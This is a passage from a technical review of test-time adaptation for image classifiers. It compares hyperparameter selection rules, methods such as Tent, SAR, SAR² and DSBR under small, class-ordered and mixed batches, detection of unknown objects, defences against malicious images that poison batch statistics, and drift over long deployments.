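| Entropy | 1.52 | 1.96 | 33.29 | 22.55 |
| Consistency | 29.79 | 23.39 | 3.90 | 24.37 |
| Neighbourhood density | 27.97 | 19.34 | 31.79 | 23.37 |
| 100 target labels | 30.29 | 32.25 | 31.81 | 23.59 |
| Oracle selection | 31.37 | 35.98 | 33.29 | 25.01 |

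Choosing Tent's settings by lowest entropy gave 1.52% accuracy, far below the source model. All the candidates minimise entropy, and a collapsed model reaches the lowest value. A model that classifies 31% of severely corrupted images correctly is still unsure about many of them, so its entropy is higher and it is not selected. For EATA, Cygert and colleagues found that as entropy fell, accuracy first rose and then dropped.

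AdaContrast failed in the same way when its settings were selected by consistency, reaching 3.90% accuracy. Part of its loss already rewards similar outputs for altered copies of an image. Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend a selection rule that is not part of the method's own loss. They suggest consistency for Tent, EATA and SAR, and neighbourhood density for AdaContrast and MEMO. These pairings usually came within a few points of oracle selection, though consistency was unreliable for EATA in the table.

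The entropy rule performs worst when at least one candidate collapses. On CIFAR100-C, Tent tuned with this rule reached 5.3% accuracy with batches of ten. With batches of 128 it reached 66.1%, close to the 67.6% from the best possible choice. Larger batches mean fewer updates over the same images, so probably even the highest learning rate no longer caused a collapse. An operator without labels can't be sure in advance that no candidate will collapse.

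Choosing settings by source accuracy guards against collapse, because a model that predicts one class for everything also fails on clean images. However, this method favours settings that change the model very little. Rusak and colleagues found that RPL models adapted to the most severe corruptions scored 69.8% on clean ImageNet on average, compared with 74.2% before adaptation. Such a loss counts against a setting even when accuracy on the corrupted images has risen. On ImageNet-C, Tent gained 10.0 points with settings chosen this way, out of a possible 13.4.

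Cygert and colleagues compared the candidate each rule selected with the candidate of median accuracy in 30 combinations of method and dataset. Selecting by entropy matched or beat the median in only eight combinations, by consistency or neighbourhood density in 13 each, and by source accuracy in 15. Selecting with another dataset did so in 22, and with 100 target labels in 24.

### Rankings depend on the rule

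The choice of rule also changes which method looks best. Averaged over the five test sets of Cygert and colleagues, the source model scored 44.2%. With oracle selection, EATA reached 50.9% and Tent 48.3%. With settings from another dataset, Tent still reached 48.0%, but EATA fell to 46.2%. EATA has more settings than Tent, and the researchers tried 16 candidates for it and eight for Tent. Oracle selection has more chances to find a good candidate when there are more to choose from, but an imperfect rule can also pick a bad one more easily.

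AdaContrast came first with oracle selection, at 51.2%, but averaged 20.7% when its settings were selected by consistency. MEMO, which resets the model for each image, stayed between 47.3% and 48.9% under every selection rule, but took about 38 times as long as Tent on ImageNet-C.

A published ranking based on oracle selection is thus weak evidence of which method will work best for an operator who has no labels. Such an operator is safer with a method that works under many settings, even if its best result is slightly worse.

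### Settings that work only on short streams

Cygert and colleagues then repeated the test images ten times to make a longer stream. On CIFAR100-C, Tent with settings taken from ImageNet-C reached 59.56% accuracy on the ordinary stream but 28.68% on the longer one, well below the source model's 53.55%. Oracle selection still reached 60.36% on the longer stream, so other candidate settings worked. On ImageNet-R, accuracy with the transferred settings fell from 38.92% to 20.20%, while the best candidate reached 38.94%.

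A higher learning rate makes the model collapse sooner, so the length of the stream limits which settings are safe. Selecting by source accuracy gave the best candidate for Tent on the longer CIFAR100-C stream and came within about a point of the best candidate's accuracy on ImageNet-R. Selecting by neighbourhood density gave a collapsed model on CIFAR100-C, with an accuracy of 1.91%.

A rule's choice can also change during a stream. When Cygert and colleagues applied the consistency rule to SAR on ImageNet-R after every batch, the rule first selected the best candidate. That candidate's accuracy then declined, and the rule switched to a better one only at around batch 1,100. A short trial can therefore favour a setting whose accuracy later declines.

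### The hold-out corruption procedure

Rusak and colleagues describe self-learning as robust to the choice of settings. They chose theirs with a version of the "another dataset" rule, before most of the evidence above existed:

1. Take the four hold-out corruptions of ImageNet-C, at all five severities, with their labels.
2. Adapt the model to them with a range of learning rates and numbers of passes over the images.
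3. Choose the combination with the lowest mCE, separately for each loss.
4. Keep that combination for the 15 test corruptions and for other datasets. (For small images, they used the hold-out corruptions of CIFAR10-C instead.)

Transfer to the 15 test corruptions is the easiest case, because each hold-out corruption belongs to one of the same four groups, as speckle noise does with Gaussian noise. The settings also transferred to ImageNet-R and to most styles of ImageNet-D. The exceptions were Quickdraw and, with EfficientNet-L2, Infograph. As a control on ImageNet-D, Rusak and colleagues tried leave-one-out cross-validation, tuning on all the sets but one and testing on the remaining set. This did worse than using the settings tuned on corrupted photographs, so tuning on more similar data does not always give better results.

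Their claim of robustness holds for some settings, but not for the learning rate and the number of passes, which they call the most critical. Results varied little between random seeds, and RPL needed neither a confidence threshold nor careful tuning of its exponent. But both entropy minimisation and RPL collapsed after enough passes. Tuning also lowered the mCE of entropy minimisation from 53.5 with the original Tent settings to 51.6 with theirs. RPL tolerates too high a learning rate better than entropy minimisation does, but an operator still has to decide when to stop adapting.

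### Transferring settings in newer work

Results from 2026 show that a transferred learning rate can still fail badly. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tuned several methods with labels on ImageNet-C and moved the rates to other datasets, repeating each stream 20 times. The figures are accuracies in percent on CIFAR10-C:

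| Method | Default rate | Rate from ImageNet-C | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 81.8 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| RoTTA | 82.3 | 73.2 | 82.3 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 | 11.2 | 75.8 |

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, may explain part of CoTTA's failure. By default, CoTTA uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 on CIFAR10-C and plain gradient descent with a rate of 0.01 on the ImageNet sets. Gradient descent multiplies the rate by the gradient, while Adam also divides by the gradient's recent size. If a gradient is steady at 0.01, a rate of 0.01 moves the parameter at each step by 0.0001 under gradient descent and by about 0.01 under Adam, so learning rates can't be compared directly across optimisers.

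For AdaContrast on ImageNet-R, the learning rate transferred from ImageNet-C raised accuracy from 26.5% to 40.8%, matching oracle selection. Sójka and colleagues also found that fixing the teacher at the source weights made choosing the learning rate less risky. Averaged over four datasets, the accuracy gap between the transferred rate and oracle selection shrank from 2.8 points to 0.1 for RoTTA and from 19.5 to 7.1 for CoTTA. However, the fixed teacher also lowered CoTTA's best achievable accuracy.

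*Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) gives a more favourable example. For a continual-learning method, which trains a model on one domain after another, the researchers chose each benchmark's learning rate using results from other benchmarks. The chosen rate was the same on every benchmark for a given type of network, 0.00003 for ResNets and 0.00001 for vision transformers. This supports starting from a rate that worked for the same type of network, although the results for DINO and MoCo show that pre-training can also matter.

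Published defaults are reasonable on the benchmark they come from. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) ran Tent on CIFAR10-C with fixed settings: Adam, a learning rate of 0.001 and one update per batch of 200. Accuracy rose by 13.29 points on average, and re-estimating the batch-norm statistics alone accounted for 12.17 of those points. Each method tested did worse than the source model on six or seven of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, mostly mild ones such as slight brightening.

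Their version of EATA had the opposite problem, a setting so strict that adaptation almost stopped. It gained 12.25 points, practically the same as re-estimation. EATA skips an image if its predicted probabilities are too similar to the average of earlier predictions, and they set the limit at a cosine similarity of 0.05. With ten equally common classes, that average is close to 0.1 for each class, so even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 0.32. The filter therefore rejects every image once the average has settled. With 1,000 classes, the similarity would be 0.03 and the image would pass. Thresholds need checking whenever the number of classes changes.

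### Automatic settings and label-free selectors

Some methods try to set the learning rates themselves. *PALM* (2024) measures how strongly each layer affects the confidence of the predictions. It updates only the layers whose gradients are small and gives higher rates to the least sensitive parameters. This avoids using one rate for the whole network, but the method still relies on the model's confidence, which can be high when the predictions are wrong.

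Another approach compares several models. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports that, after adaptation, a model's accuracy on shifted images tends to follow a straight line when plotted against its accuracy on source images. The rate at which pairs of models agree follows a similar line and can be measured without labels. Models adapted with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of steps lay on the same line, so the researchers could use the line to rank these settings. On CIFAR10-C, the model they chose was within one point of the best. The operator needs several models and labelled source images, and has to run every candidate.

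No selector can succeed if its information is the same in two situations that need different choices. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove that if both situations are equally likely, any selector is wrong at least half the time. They give an example with two classes whose scores centre on −2 and 2, with a boundary at 0. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 and the average score in deployment rises to 1. There are two possible causes:

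- All scores have risen by 1. Moving the boundary to 1 lowers the error from 8.0% to 2.3%.
- The scores are unchanged, but the second class now makes up 75% of the images. Moving the boundary to 1 raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%.

A selector that uses only the average can't distinguish between these cases. Batch size also matters, because a small batch gives a noisy average. In the same example with equally common classes, moving the boundary helps only if the shift exceeds about 0.5 with a batch of 20 images, or 0.25 with 80.

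Jhawar and Wang then tested selectors that choose between the source model, re-estimation, Tent, DeYO and ROID. They ran each method on the same CIFAR100-C images in two orders, and the best choice changed in 157 of 270 pairs. Compared with always choosing the best option, a selector that ignored order lost 1.25 points on average, while one that tracked how the source model's outputs changed along the stream lost 0.31. Always keeping the source model lost 4.98. They trained the selectors on labelled examples with other corruptions, so the method needs a labelled benchmark but no target labels. In a further test with randomised deployments, the order-aware selector lost its advantage.

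### A procedure

1. Make a short list of candidates. Start from the published rate for the same method, optimiser and type of network, and scale it with the batch size. For Tent on ImageNet models, Sójka and colleagues use gradient descent at 0.00025 for batches of 64, which becomes about 0.00004 for batches of ten. Try this rate, a quarter of it and a sixteenth, with one update per batch. Include the source model and, if the network has batch normalisation, re-estimation alone. Very high rates mainly add risk: the list used by Cygert and colleagues went up to 0.001 for batches of ten, about 26 times the scaled rate.

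2. Rehearse on labelled images. Apply the hold-out corruptions, or damage closer to the expected shift, to labelled source images. Copy the planned batch size and image order, and make the stream as long as the model will run between resets. Remove every setting that ends below the source model, and choose the lower rate when two settings are within a point of each other.

3. Run the surviving candidates on a recorded stream of target images. Test each adapted model on clean source images, with batch statistics recomputed for those images. Reject a model that has lost a large part of its accuracy there, but do not simply pick the highest score, because that favours settings that barely adapt. Never choose by the loss the method minimises.

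4. Label 100 randomly chosen images from the recorded stream, including some from near its end, and score every remaining candidate on them. This is enough to expose a collapse but not to separate good settings. If one setting is right on eight images that another gets wrong, and the reverse happens on two, its lead is six points with a standard error of about three. Confirming a lead of one point between settings that differ on 10% of images would take about 4,000 labels.

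5. Adapt only if the best setting clearly beats both the source model and re-estimation. On ImageNetV2, choosing with 100 labels gave Tent 57.69%, below the source model's 58.72%. In the 30 comparisons of Cygert and colleagues, settings from another dataset matched or beat those chosen with 100 labels 17 times, but their failures were worse. For EATA on ImageNet-C, they gave 14.60%, against 32.25% with the labels. The labels are therefore most useful as a check on the setting chosen in rehearsal. (An operator could also train on them, as in active test-time adaptation, the subject of *WISE-ATTA* (2026), but would then need other labels for the check.)

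6. If no target labels are available, use the lowest rate that gave a clear gain in rehearsal, or keep the source model if none did. Repeat the procedure after any change to the model, optimiser, batch size, number of classes or time between resets.

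## Handling small, ordered, mixed and hostile batches

Most of the results so far come from streams that suit adaptation, where each batch holds dozens of images in random class order, all with the same kind of damage. Few deployments work like this. A door camera may send one image at a time, a production line may send hundreds of images of one product in a row, and a public website receives images with many kinds of damage at once. Some images may show objects that are not on the class list, and some may come from a person who wants the model to fail.

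### How a batch distorts its own statistics

Batch normalisation is the first part of the network to degrade, because its means and standard deviations depend on which images are in the batch.

Small batches give noisy estimates. If a channel's values vary between images with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 64 images is typically off by 0.125, and the mean of four images by 0.5. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran Tent on a batch-normalised ResNet-50 in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* and found that accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than eight images per batch.

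A run of images from one class does damage even without distribution shift, because re-estimating the mean and standard deviation from each batch removes whatever its images have in common, which here is their class. Suppose a channel responds to fur. It averages 2 on dogs and −2 on cars, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the training set had equal numbers of both. The stored mean is then 0 and the stored standard deviation is about 2.24, so a dog picture with a value of 1 normalises to 0.45. In a batch that contains only dogs, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the same picture normalises to −1, close to the −0.89 that an average car gets with the stored statistics. If a later layer separated dogs from cars by sign alone, its error on dogs would rise from about 2% to 50%.

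No single correction works for mixed corruptions. As with the mixed regions described earlier, one mean per channel can't fit groups of images that have shifted in different directions. Tent's learned shift β has the same limitation, since every group gets the same value.

Niu and colleagues tested small, ordered and mixed batches at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. Without adaptation, the batch-normalised ResNet-50 classified 18.0% of the images correctly. Tent lowered this to 2.1% when the images arrived in class order, to 2.3% when all 15 corruptions were mixed, and to 0.1% when the images arrived one at a time.

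Group and layer normalisation avoid the faulty statistics because they compute statistics separately for each image, but the training step can still do harm. In the class-ordered test, 100 images of each class arrive in a row, so a batch of 64 contains only one or two classes, and every update pushes the shared parameters towards them. Tent lowered the accuracy of a group-normalised ResNet-50 in all three conditions.

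### SAR

Niu and colleagues designed SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation) for networks with group or layer normalisation. Like Tent, it updates only the affine parameters, but it adds an entropy cut-off, a search for flat minima and an emergency reset.

The cut-off excludes every image whose entropy is above 0.4 · ln K, where K is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes the limit is 2.76, roughly the entropy of a prediction split evenly over 16 classes. On severe Gaussian noise, 12,710 of 50,000 images passed, so the ResNet-50 learned from about a quarter of the stream.

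Niu and colleagues noticed that gradients grew suddenly before a collapse and then fell almost to zero. They wanted to exclude the images with large gradients, but gradient sizes differ so much between networks and corruptions that no single limit worked for all of them. Entropy over K classes always lies between 0 and ln K, so a limit on entropy is easier to set.

Some of the images that pass still produce harmful updates. SAR therefore looks for weights where a bad update does little damage. With E for the entropy and θ for the adjustable weights, it minimises

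max E(θ + ε), over all changes ε of length at most ρ

This is the highest entropy within a small distance ρ of the current weights. Finding it exactly would be slow, so each update takes a short cut:

1. Compute the gradient g of the entropy.
2. Move the weights temporarily by ρ · g/‖g‖, the direction in which the entropy rises fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the second gradient to them.

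SAR's default step length, ρ, is 0.05. At the bottom of a narrow valley with a curvature of 100, a step of that length raises the loss by ½ · 100 · 0.05² = 0.125, compared with 0.00125 in a broad valley with a curvature of 1. SAR's loss is therefore lower in the broad valley.

SAR's emergency reset uses a moving average of the prediction entropy. A collapsed model's predictions have almost no entropy, so when the average falls below a small threshold, SAR resets the affine parameters to their source values.

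On class-ordered streams, plain entropy minimisation gave a ViT-Base an accuracy of 47.6%. SAR's cut-off raised it to 53.1%, its search for flat minima to 54.5%, and its reset to 58.2%. The gain from the reset came from snow, where accuracy rose from 19.7% to 49.1%, and frost, where it rose from 22.1% to 48.3%. On these two corruptions the model still collapsed, but SAR detected the collapse and reset the model.

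The reset can also miss a failure. On class-ordered images, SAR lowered the group-normalised ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 7.1% under elastic distortion and from 40.4% to 23.9% under snow, compared with no adaptation.

### What SAR² adds

*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR to SAR², which keeps the cut-off and the search for flat minima and adds two penalties on the network's embeddings. Embeddings from a single image, or from a run of one class, give little information about how the model treats its other classes. SAR² therefore keeps a bank with one average embedding per predicted class, revised as images arrive, and uses the stored averages for classes missing from the current batch. Model updates begin only once the bank holds 100 classes.

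The inequity penalty takes the mean of all the class averages and asks the classifier for its prediction p′ at that point. A model that favours no class should be completely unsure there. The penalty is

ln K − H(p′)

With four classes, a prediction that spreads probability evenly gives a penalty of 0, while probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.45. The redundancy penalty sums the squared correlations between different dimensions of the embeddings. These correlations rose steeply when a model collapsed, and stayed level or fell while adaptation was still helping.

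The next table gives accuracies in percent at severity 5:

| Network and method | Class order | Mixed corruptions | One image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (group norm), source | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Tent | 22.0 | 13.4 | 21.5 |
| SAR | 37.2 | 38.3 | 34.5 |
| SAR² | 51.7 | 43.3 | 53.8 |
| ViT-Base, source | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 47.3 | 16.5 | 47.7 |
| SAR | 58.0 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
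| SAR² | 64.6 | 61.2 | 67.4 |

SAR² also fixed the two ResNet failures above, with 54.0% on elastic distortion and 56.1% on snow. Its gains were smallest on mixed corruptions, where balancing the classes can't provide one correction that suits every image.

Part of the improvement may come from faster learning, because SAR² used learning rates four to five times as high as SAR's. The penalties may make those rates safe, but the two effects can't be separated using the table. SAR² also took 226 seconds for 50,000 images, against 115 for SAR and 110 for Tent. A faster version that skips some images took 163 seconds and lost 0.4 points on mixed corruptions.

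The cautious alternative is to reset the model after every image, as MEMO does, so neither the order nor the mixture of images can affect the results. MEMO scored about 31% with the ResNet and 39% with the transformer in all three conditions, but it needed more than 15 hours for the same 50,000 images.

### NOTE, LAME and DELTA

NOTE, an earlier method from 2022, corrects the stored statistics with those of the current image, but only where the difference is too large to be due to chance. It also keeps a small memory of past images, balanced by predicted class, and trains on that memory instead of on the latest batch. Kang and Guo's memory for CAMA uses a similar idea.

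LAME, also from 2022, adjusts only the model's outputs, so errors cannot build up in the weights. It changes the class probabilities within a batch so that images with similar embeddings get similar predictions. This suits runs of one class, where neighbouring images usually belong to the same class, but it can do little for a batch of one image.

DELTA (2023) normalises with a running average of recent batch statistics, which reduces the noise from any one batch. It also gives more weight to images whose predicted class has been rare, much as DSBR does.

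### Streams that lack some classes

A model trained on hundreds of products may be used for weeks on a production line that makes only ten of them. Even if the images arrive in random order, most classes never appear. Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues (2026) studied the effect on the absent classes in *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance*. In a small demonstration, they adapted a digit classifier to noisy images of a single digit. Accuracy on all ten digits first rose and then fell, as the embeddings of the other digits moved towards those of the digit used for adaptation.

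They trace the fall to the learned shift β in the normalisation layers. Each update moves β in the direction that raises the common class's score. Because β applies to every image, this also raises that class's score on images of other classes.

The remedy changes each class score before the entropy is computed:

adjusted score = f(j) + τ · log π(j)

Here π(j) is an estimate of how common class j is in the stream, and τ is normally 1. To get π, the method counts the predictions for each class in a batch, takes the square roots of the counts, and scales the roots to sum to one. With 90 predictions for class A and 10 for class B, this gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The method then averages these shares with earlier estimates.

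Raising the score of a class that the model already predicts too often weakens the push towards that class, because the adjusted predictions for its images are close to certain and the entropy gradient fades near certainty. Suppose there are ten images and two classes. A scores 4 higher than B on nine images, and B scores 4 higher than A on the tenth. Without the adjustment, each image pushes the shared shift towards its higher-scoring class with a strength of 0.071, giving a net push of 0.57 towards A. With the adjustment, each of the nine pushes with a strength of only 0.031 and the tenth pushes back with 0.143, so the net push towards A falls to 0.13.

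In the same example, if the model's output for the image of B favoured B by only 1, the adjustment of log 3, or 1.10, would outweigh that lead, and the update would push the image towards A. Rare classes therefore benefit only if the model recognises them fairly clearly.

Weerasinghe and colleagues tested the adjustment on streams that contained 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and were three times as long as usual. They measured accuracy on held-out images from all 1,000 classes, at the highest severity and averaged over the stream. A batch-normalised ResNet-50 scored 18.0% without adaptation. The adjustment raised Tent's accuracy from 23.7% to 34.4% and SAR's from 32.6% to 34.5%. With Tent alone, the best accuracy during the run was 64% above the average, which suggests a steep decline, and the adjustment cut this gap to 5%. On DomainNet-126, where image style changes, the adjustment improved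 Tent by only half a point.

The adjustment can reduce accuracy when the estimate of π is wrong. The vision transformer needed 100 steps to estimate π before the adjustment began, because an early error could cause a collapse. On low-contrast images, the adjustment lowered EATA's accuracy from 10.7% to 6.9%.

### The June 2026 comparison

In June 2026, Nielen and colleagues compared five methods under the same three conditions at severity 5 of ImageNet-C. The figures are accuracies in percent. DSBR appears twice, once with a fast running average of the predicted class shares (α = 0.9) and once with a slow one (α = 0.99).

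| Network and method | Class order | Mixed corruptions | One image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (group norm), source | 31.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Tent | 30.3 | 32.1 | 30.8 |
| SAR | 37.8 | 38.5 | 35.8 |
| ROID | 2.7 | 37.6 | 0.1 |
| DeYO | 44.1 | 39.4 | 43.9 |
| DSBR, fast | 38.2 | 41.4 | 38.3 |
| DSBR, slow | 46.8 | 43.0 | 41.6 |
| ViT-B/16, source | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Tent | 53.0 | 33.1 | 51.7 |
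| SAR | 56.2 | 53.7 | 56.2 |
| ROID | 86.4 | 57.2 | 0.1 |
| DeYO | 62.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| DSBR, fast | 42.2 | 59.5 | 55.9 |
| DSBR, slow | 56.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 |

No method was best in every condition. With both networks, Slow DSBR was best on mixed corruptions and DeYO was best on single images. On class-ordered streams, the best method depended on the network.

Tent raised the transformer's accuracy by 12 to 13 points on class-ordered and single images, but lowered it from 39.8% to 33.1% on mixed corruptions. Mixing alone does not explain the harm, because Niu and colleagues found that at severity 3 Tent raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2% on the same mixture. The mixed stream is also 15 times as long as a stream with one corruption (750,000 images against 50,000), which gives the model more time to collapse.

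ROID has both the best and the worst results in the table. Its worst accuracy, 0.1%, is what guessing would give with 1,000 classes. A likely cause is that ROID scales each image's weight between the smallest and largest weights in its batch. In a batch of one image these are equal, so the calculation divides by zero.

Nielen and colleagues found that ROID with a vision transformer scored 86.4% on class-ordered images, 22 points above its result on shuffled ones. Order can help a method that pools evidence, because 64 consecutive pictures of one class all provide evidence for the same label. But with the group-normalised ResNet, they found that ROID scored only 2.7% on class-ordered images. *Adapt in the Wild* reports 54.8% with the transformer and 39.5% with the ResNet under the same condition. The two groups may have set ROID's correction for class frequencies differently. An operator should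 not rely on either pair of figures without a trial run.

The fast version of DSBR did worse than Tent on class-ordered images with the transformer. Its running average covers about 640 images, or six to seven classes in this test. The current class therefore looks far too common even when every prediction is right, so DSBR gives images of that class little weight. The slow version's average covers about 64 classes, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

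This comparison doesn't include SAR². DeYO's scores with the group-normalised ResNet-50 differ by less than a point between the two papers, so the ResNet figures are roughly comparable. On that basis, SAR² would be clearly ahead on class-ordered and single images and level with slow DSBR on mixed ones. The transformer figures can't be compared this way because the two papers' models were ten points apart before adaptation.

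If the operator can sort images by camera or shuffle them in a queue, it is worth doing so before choosing among these methods. If predictions can't wait, the model can predict immediately and train later on stored images in shuffled order.

### Objects outside the class list

An ordinary classifier divides all its probability among the classes it knows, so it assigns one of those classes even to a picture of something else. The usual safeguard is to reject low-confidence predictions, but entropy minimisation weakens it by raising confidence on unknown objects too. If a known object has a top probability of 0.8 and an unknown one 0.5, a threshold of 0.7 separates them. If adaptation raises these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.85, both objects pass. A higher threshold would still separate them, but no threshold would if the model became as confident about the unknown object as about the known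 one.

Unknown objects can also distort the update. Their confidence is often intermediate, which is where the entropy gradient is strongest.

SoTTA, a method from 2023, tries to keep them out by training only on a memory of images that the model classified with high confidence. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested it against other methods. Half of each batch came from CIFAR-10-C, and the other half were corrupted images of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10-C's ten classes. ROC-AUC measures how well the model's confidence separates known objects from unknown ones. Both columns in the table are in percent.

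| Method | Accuracy on known classes | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.7 | 77.9 |
| Tent | 85.3 | 70.0 |
| SoTTA | 86.3 | 68.1 |
| OSTTA | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| SAR (batch norm) | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs | 85.1 | 83.0 |
| UniEnt with Tent | 84.6 | 87.2 |

SoTTA had the highest accuracy but was the worst at detecting unknown images. Its filter rejected 68% of the house numbers, but the rest still entered the updates, and training on confident images makes the model more confident in general. OSTTA skips images whose confidence falls after an update. UniEnt sorts images into probably known and probably unknown, then lowers prediction entropy for the first group and raises it for the second, which is probably why it separated known from unknown images best.

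The sigmoid version gives each class its own probability. These need not add up to one, so the model can give every class a low probability. The last layer has to be retrained on labelled source images, but the change added almost no running time.

Even a good method rejects some known objects along with the unknown ones. At the entropy threshold that best balanced rejecting unknown images with keeping known ones, UniEnt rejected 89.5% of the house numbers but accepted and correctly classified only 65.2% of the known objects. Tent rejected 59.8% of the house numbers and accepted and correctly classified 70.2% of the known objects. SAR's own cut-off caught only 9% of the unknown images, so it should not also be used to detect them.

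UniEnt's lead did not hold in larger tests. Li and Shelhamer mixed ImageNet-C with equally corrupted images of objects outside the ImageNet classes, and ran the methods without resets. With a batch-normalised ResNet-50 and equal numbers of known and unknown objects, UniEnt's ROC-AUC was 50.1%, about chance, and Tent's was 42.7%. The source model was already below chance at 43.5%, so adaptation could do little further harm. A vision transformer with SAR reached 68.5%. On ImageNet-R the ranking reversed, and SoTTA scored 78.0% against UniEnt's 39.2%.

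As the share of unknown objects in each batch rose from 25% to 75%, SAR's accuracy on known classes fell from 29.6% to 18.4% with the batch-normalised ResNet but stayed between 53.7% and 55.6% with the transformer.

An operator who expects unknown objects should include some in the labelled trial and measure rejection separately from accuracy. Using the source model to decide whether to reject an input, and the adapted model only to name the class, might avoid the harm to rejection that Tent caused on CIFAR-10-C. This requires a second pass through a network, and Li and Shelhamer did not test it.

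### Malicious images

A manipulated picture can change only its own prediction when the model is fixed, but when the model adapts, the picture can also change the predictions for other people's pictures through the batch statistics and the updates.

Malicious images change the batch statistics immediately. If a channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ten of the 200 images in a batch are given a value of 10, the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 2.4. An untouched image with a value of 1 then normalises to 0.21 instead of 1. An attacker who can calculate such effects through every layer can use them to cause a chosen mistake. Harmful weight updates act more slowly but persist after the malicious images have gone.

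Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how many malicious images an attacker needs in a batch of 200 to make the model assign one innocent image a particular wrong class. On ImageNet-C at medium severity, ten malicious images succeeded in at least 92.8% of trials against all six methods tested, including Tent and RPL, and five succeeded in 58% to 81% of trials. CIFAR-10-C was harder to attack: ten images succeeded in about a quarter of trials, and the attacker needed 40 for success rates above 80%.

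The attack succeeded most often against re-estimation without any training, at 99.5% with ten images. Skipping the training step therefore protects against collapse but not against this attack. Limiting the influence of unlikely labels, as RPL does, also gave little protection, and the attack succeeded 96.0% of the time.

An attacker can also try to raise the error across the whole batch. When 20 of 200 images were malicious, Tent's error on the remaining ImageNet-C images rose from 45.5% to 75.0%. Inspecting the images is not a reliable defence, because the attack also worked with changes too small to notice when the attacker controlled 32 of the 200.

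Wu and colleagues tried several defences on ImageNet-C:

- Starting from a model trained to resist manipulated images cut the success rate by about 80% when there were eight malicious images. With 32, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.
- Giving the stored statistics a weight of 0.6 and the batch statistics 0.4 lowered the success rate of 20 malicious images to about 20% on such a resistant model. Accuracy on corrupted images suffered only when the stored statistics had more weight than that.
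- Using only stored statistics in the last few layers helped further, because the attack distorted those layers most.

Mixing in the stored statistics takes almost no extra work for an operator who already does it to cope with small batches. Group or layer normalisation prevents malicious images from acting through the batch statistics, but they can still influence the updates.

### How much access an attacker needs

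The success rates above apply to an attacker who knows the model's current weights and can read the other images in the batch. Wu and colleagues give a malicious insider as an example. An outside customer of a cloud service would normally have neither kind of access, and the weights change with every update.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, therefore place stricter limits on the attacker, who knows only the source model, sees only the predictions for their own images, and shares the stream with other users. Every image the attacker submits counts towards their budget. When the researchers tested existing attacks under realistic conditions, adaptation methods were more robust than earlier work had suggested.

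They also designed a stronger attack that obeys the rules. The attacker keeps a private copy of the source model and adjusts it to match the deployed model's outputs. This worked about as well as seeing the real weights. The risk to a public service is thus smaller than the 2023 figures imply but still real, especially if the service adapts a well-known open model. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attacker who targets particular images without access to other users' data.

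Su and colleagues found four features that make methods harder to poison: skipping images that the model classifies with low confidence, averaging predictions over altered copies of each image, averaging the model's weights over time, and randomly returning some weights to their source values. Skipping low-confidence images alone does not stop an attacker who submits images that the model classifies confidently and wrongly.

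Later defences also need testing against an attacker who knows about them. MedBN, for example, replaces the batch mean with the median, which a few extreme values can hardly move. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes another defence, SAFER, which combines predictions for randomly altered copies of each image. SAFER withstood malicious images made without knowledge of it, even with a stronger standard attack, but an attack designed around the random alterations defeated it.

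The simplest protection against malicious images is to control whose images share a batch. A factory that adapts only to its own cameras faces little risk from outsiders. A service that accepts uploads from strangers can keep separate statistics and adapted weights for each customer, so that malicious images harm only the account that sent them. If that is impractical, the service should leave the model fixed or use a method that adapts to each image separately and then resets the model.

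## Running for a long time: drift, resets and anchors to the original model

A method that gains ten points on one corruption can still ruin a model over weeks of use. Many benchmark runs hide this because they return the model to its source weights before each new corruption. Without resets, a deployed model starts every update from weights that all earlier updates have changed, including those based on wrong predictions. After n updates the weights are

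θ(n) = θ(0) + (d₁ + … + dₙ) + (e₁ + … + eₙ)

Here θ(0) stands for the source weights, each d for the change that true labels would have caused, and each e for the extra change that wrong predictions cause. In self-learning, these errors tend to add up instead of partly cancelling out as independent errors would, because a model changed by one error is more likely to repeat it.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, simulated drift with two equally common classes, centred at 0 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier started with the correct centres. After each batch of ten samples, it moved each class's centre 5% of the way towards the mean of the samples it had assigned to that class. Left alone, it stayed accurate. The researchers then relabelled 10% of the correctly recognised samples of the second class as the first class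 at every step. The first class's centre drifted towards the second class, and the classifier assigned more samples to the first class until it assigned all of them there. A small error rate can therefore cause collapse if the errors always favour the same class.

### The Continually Changing Corruptions benchmark

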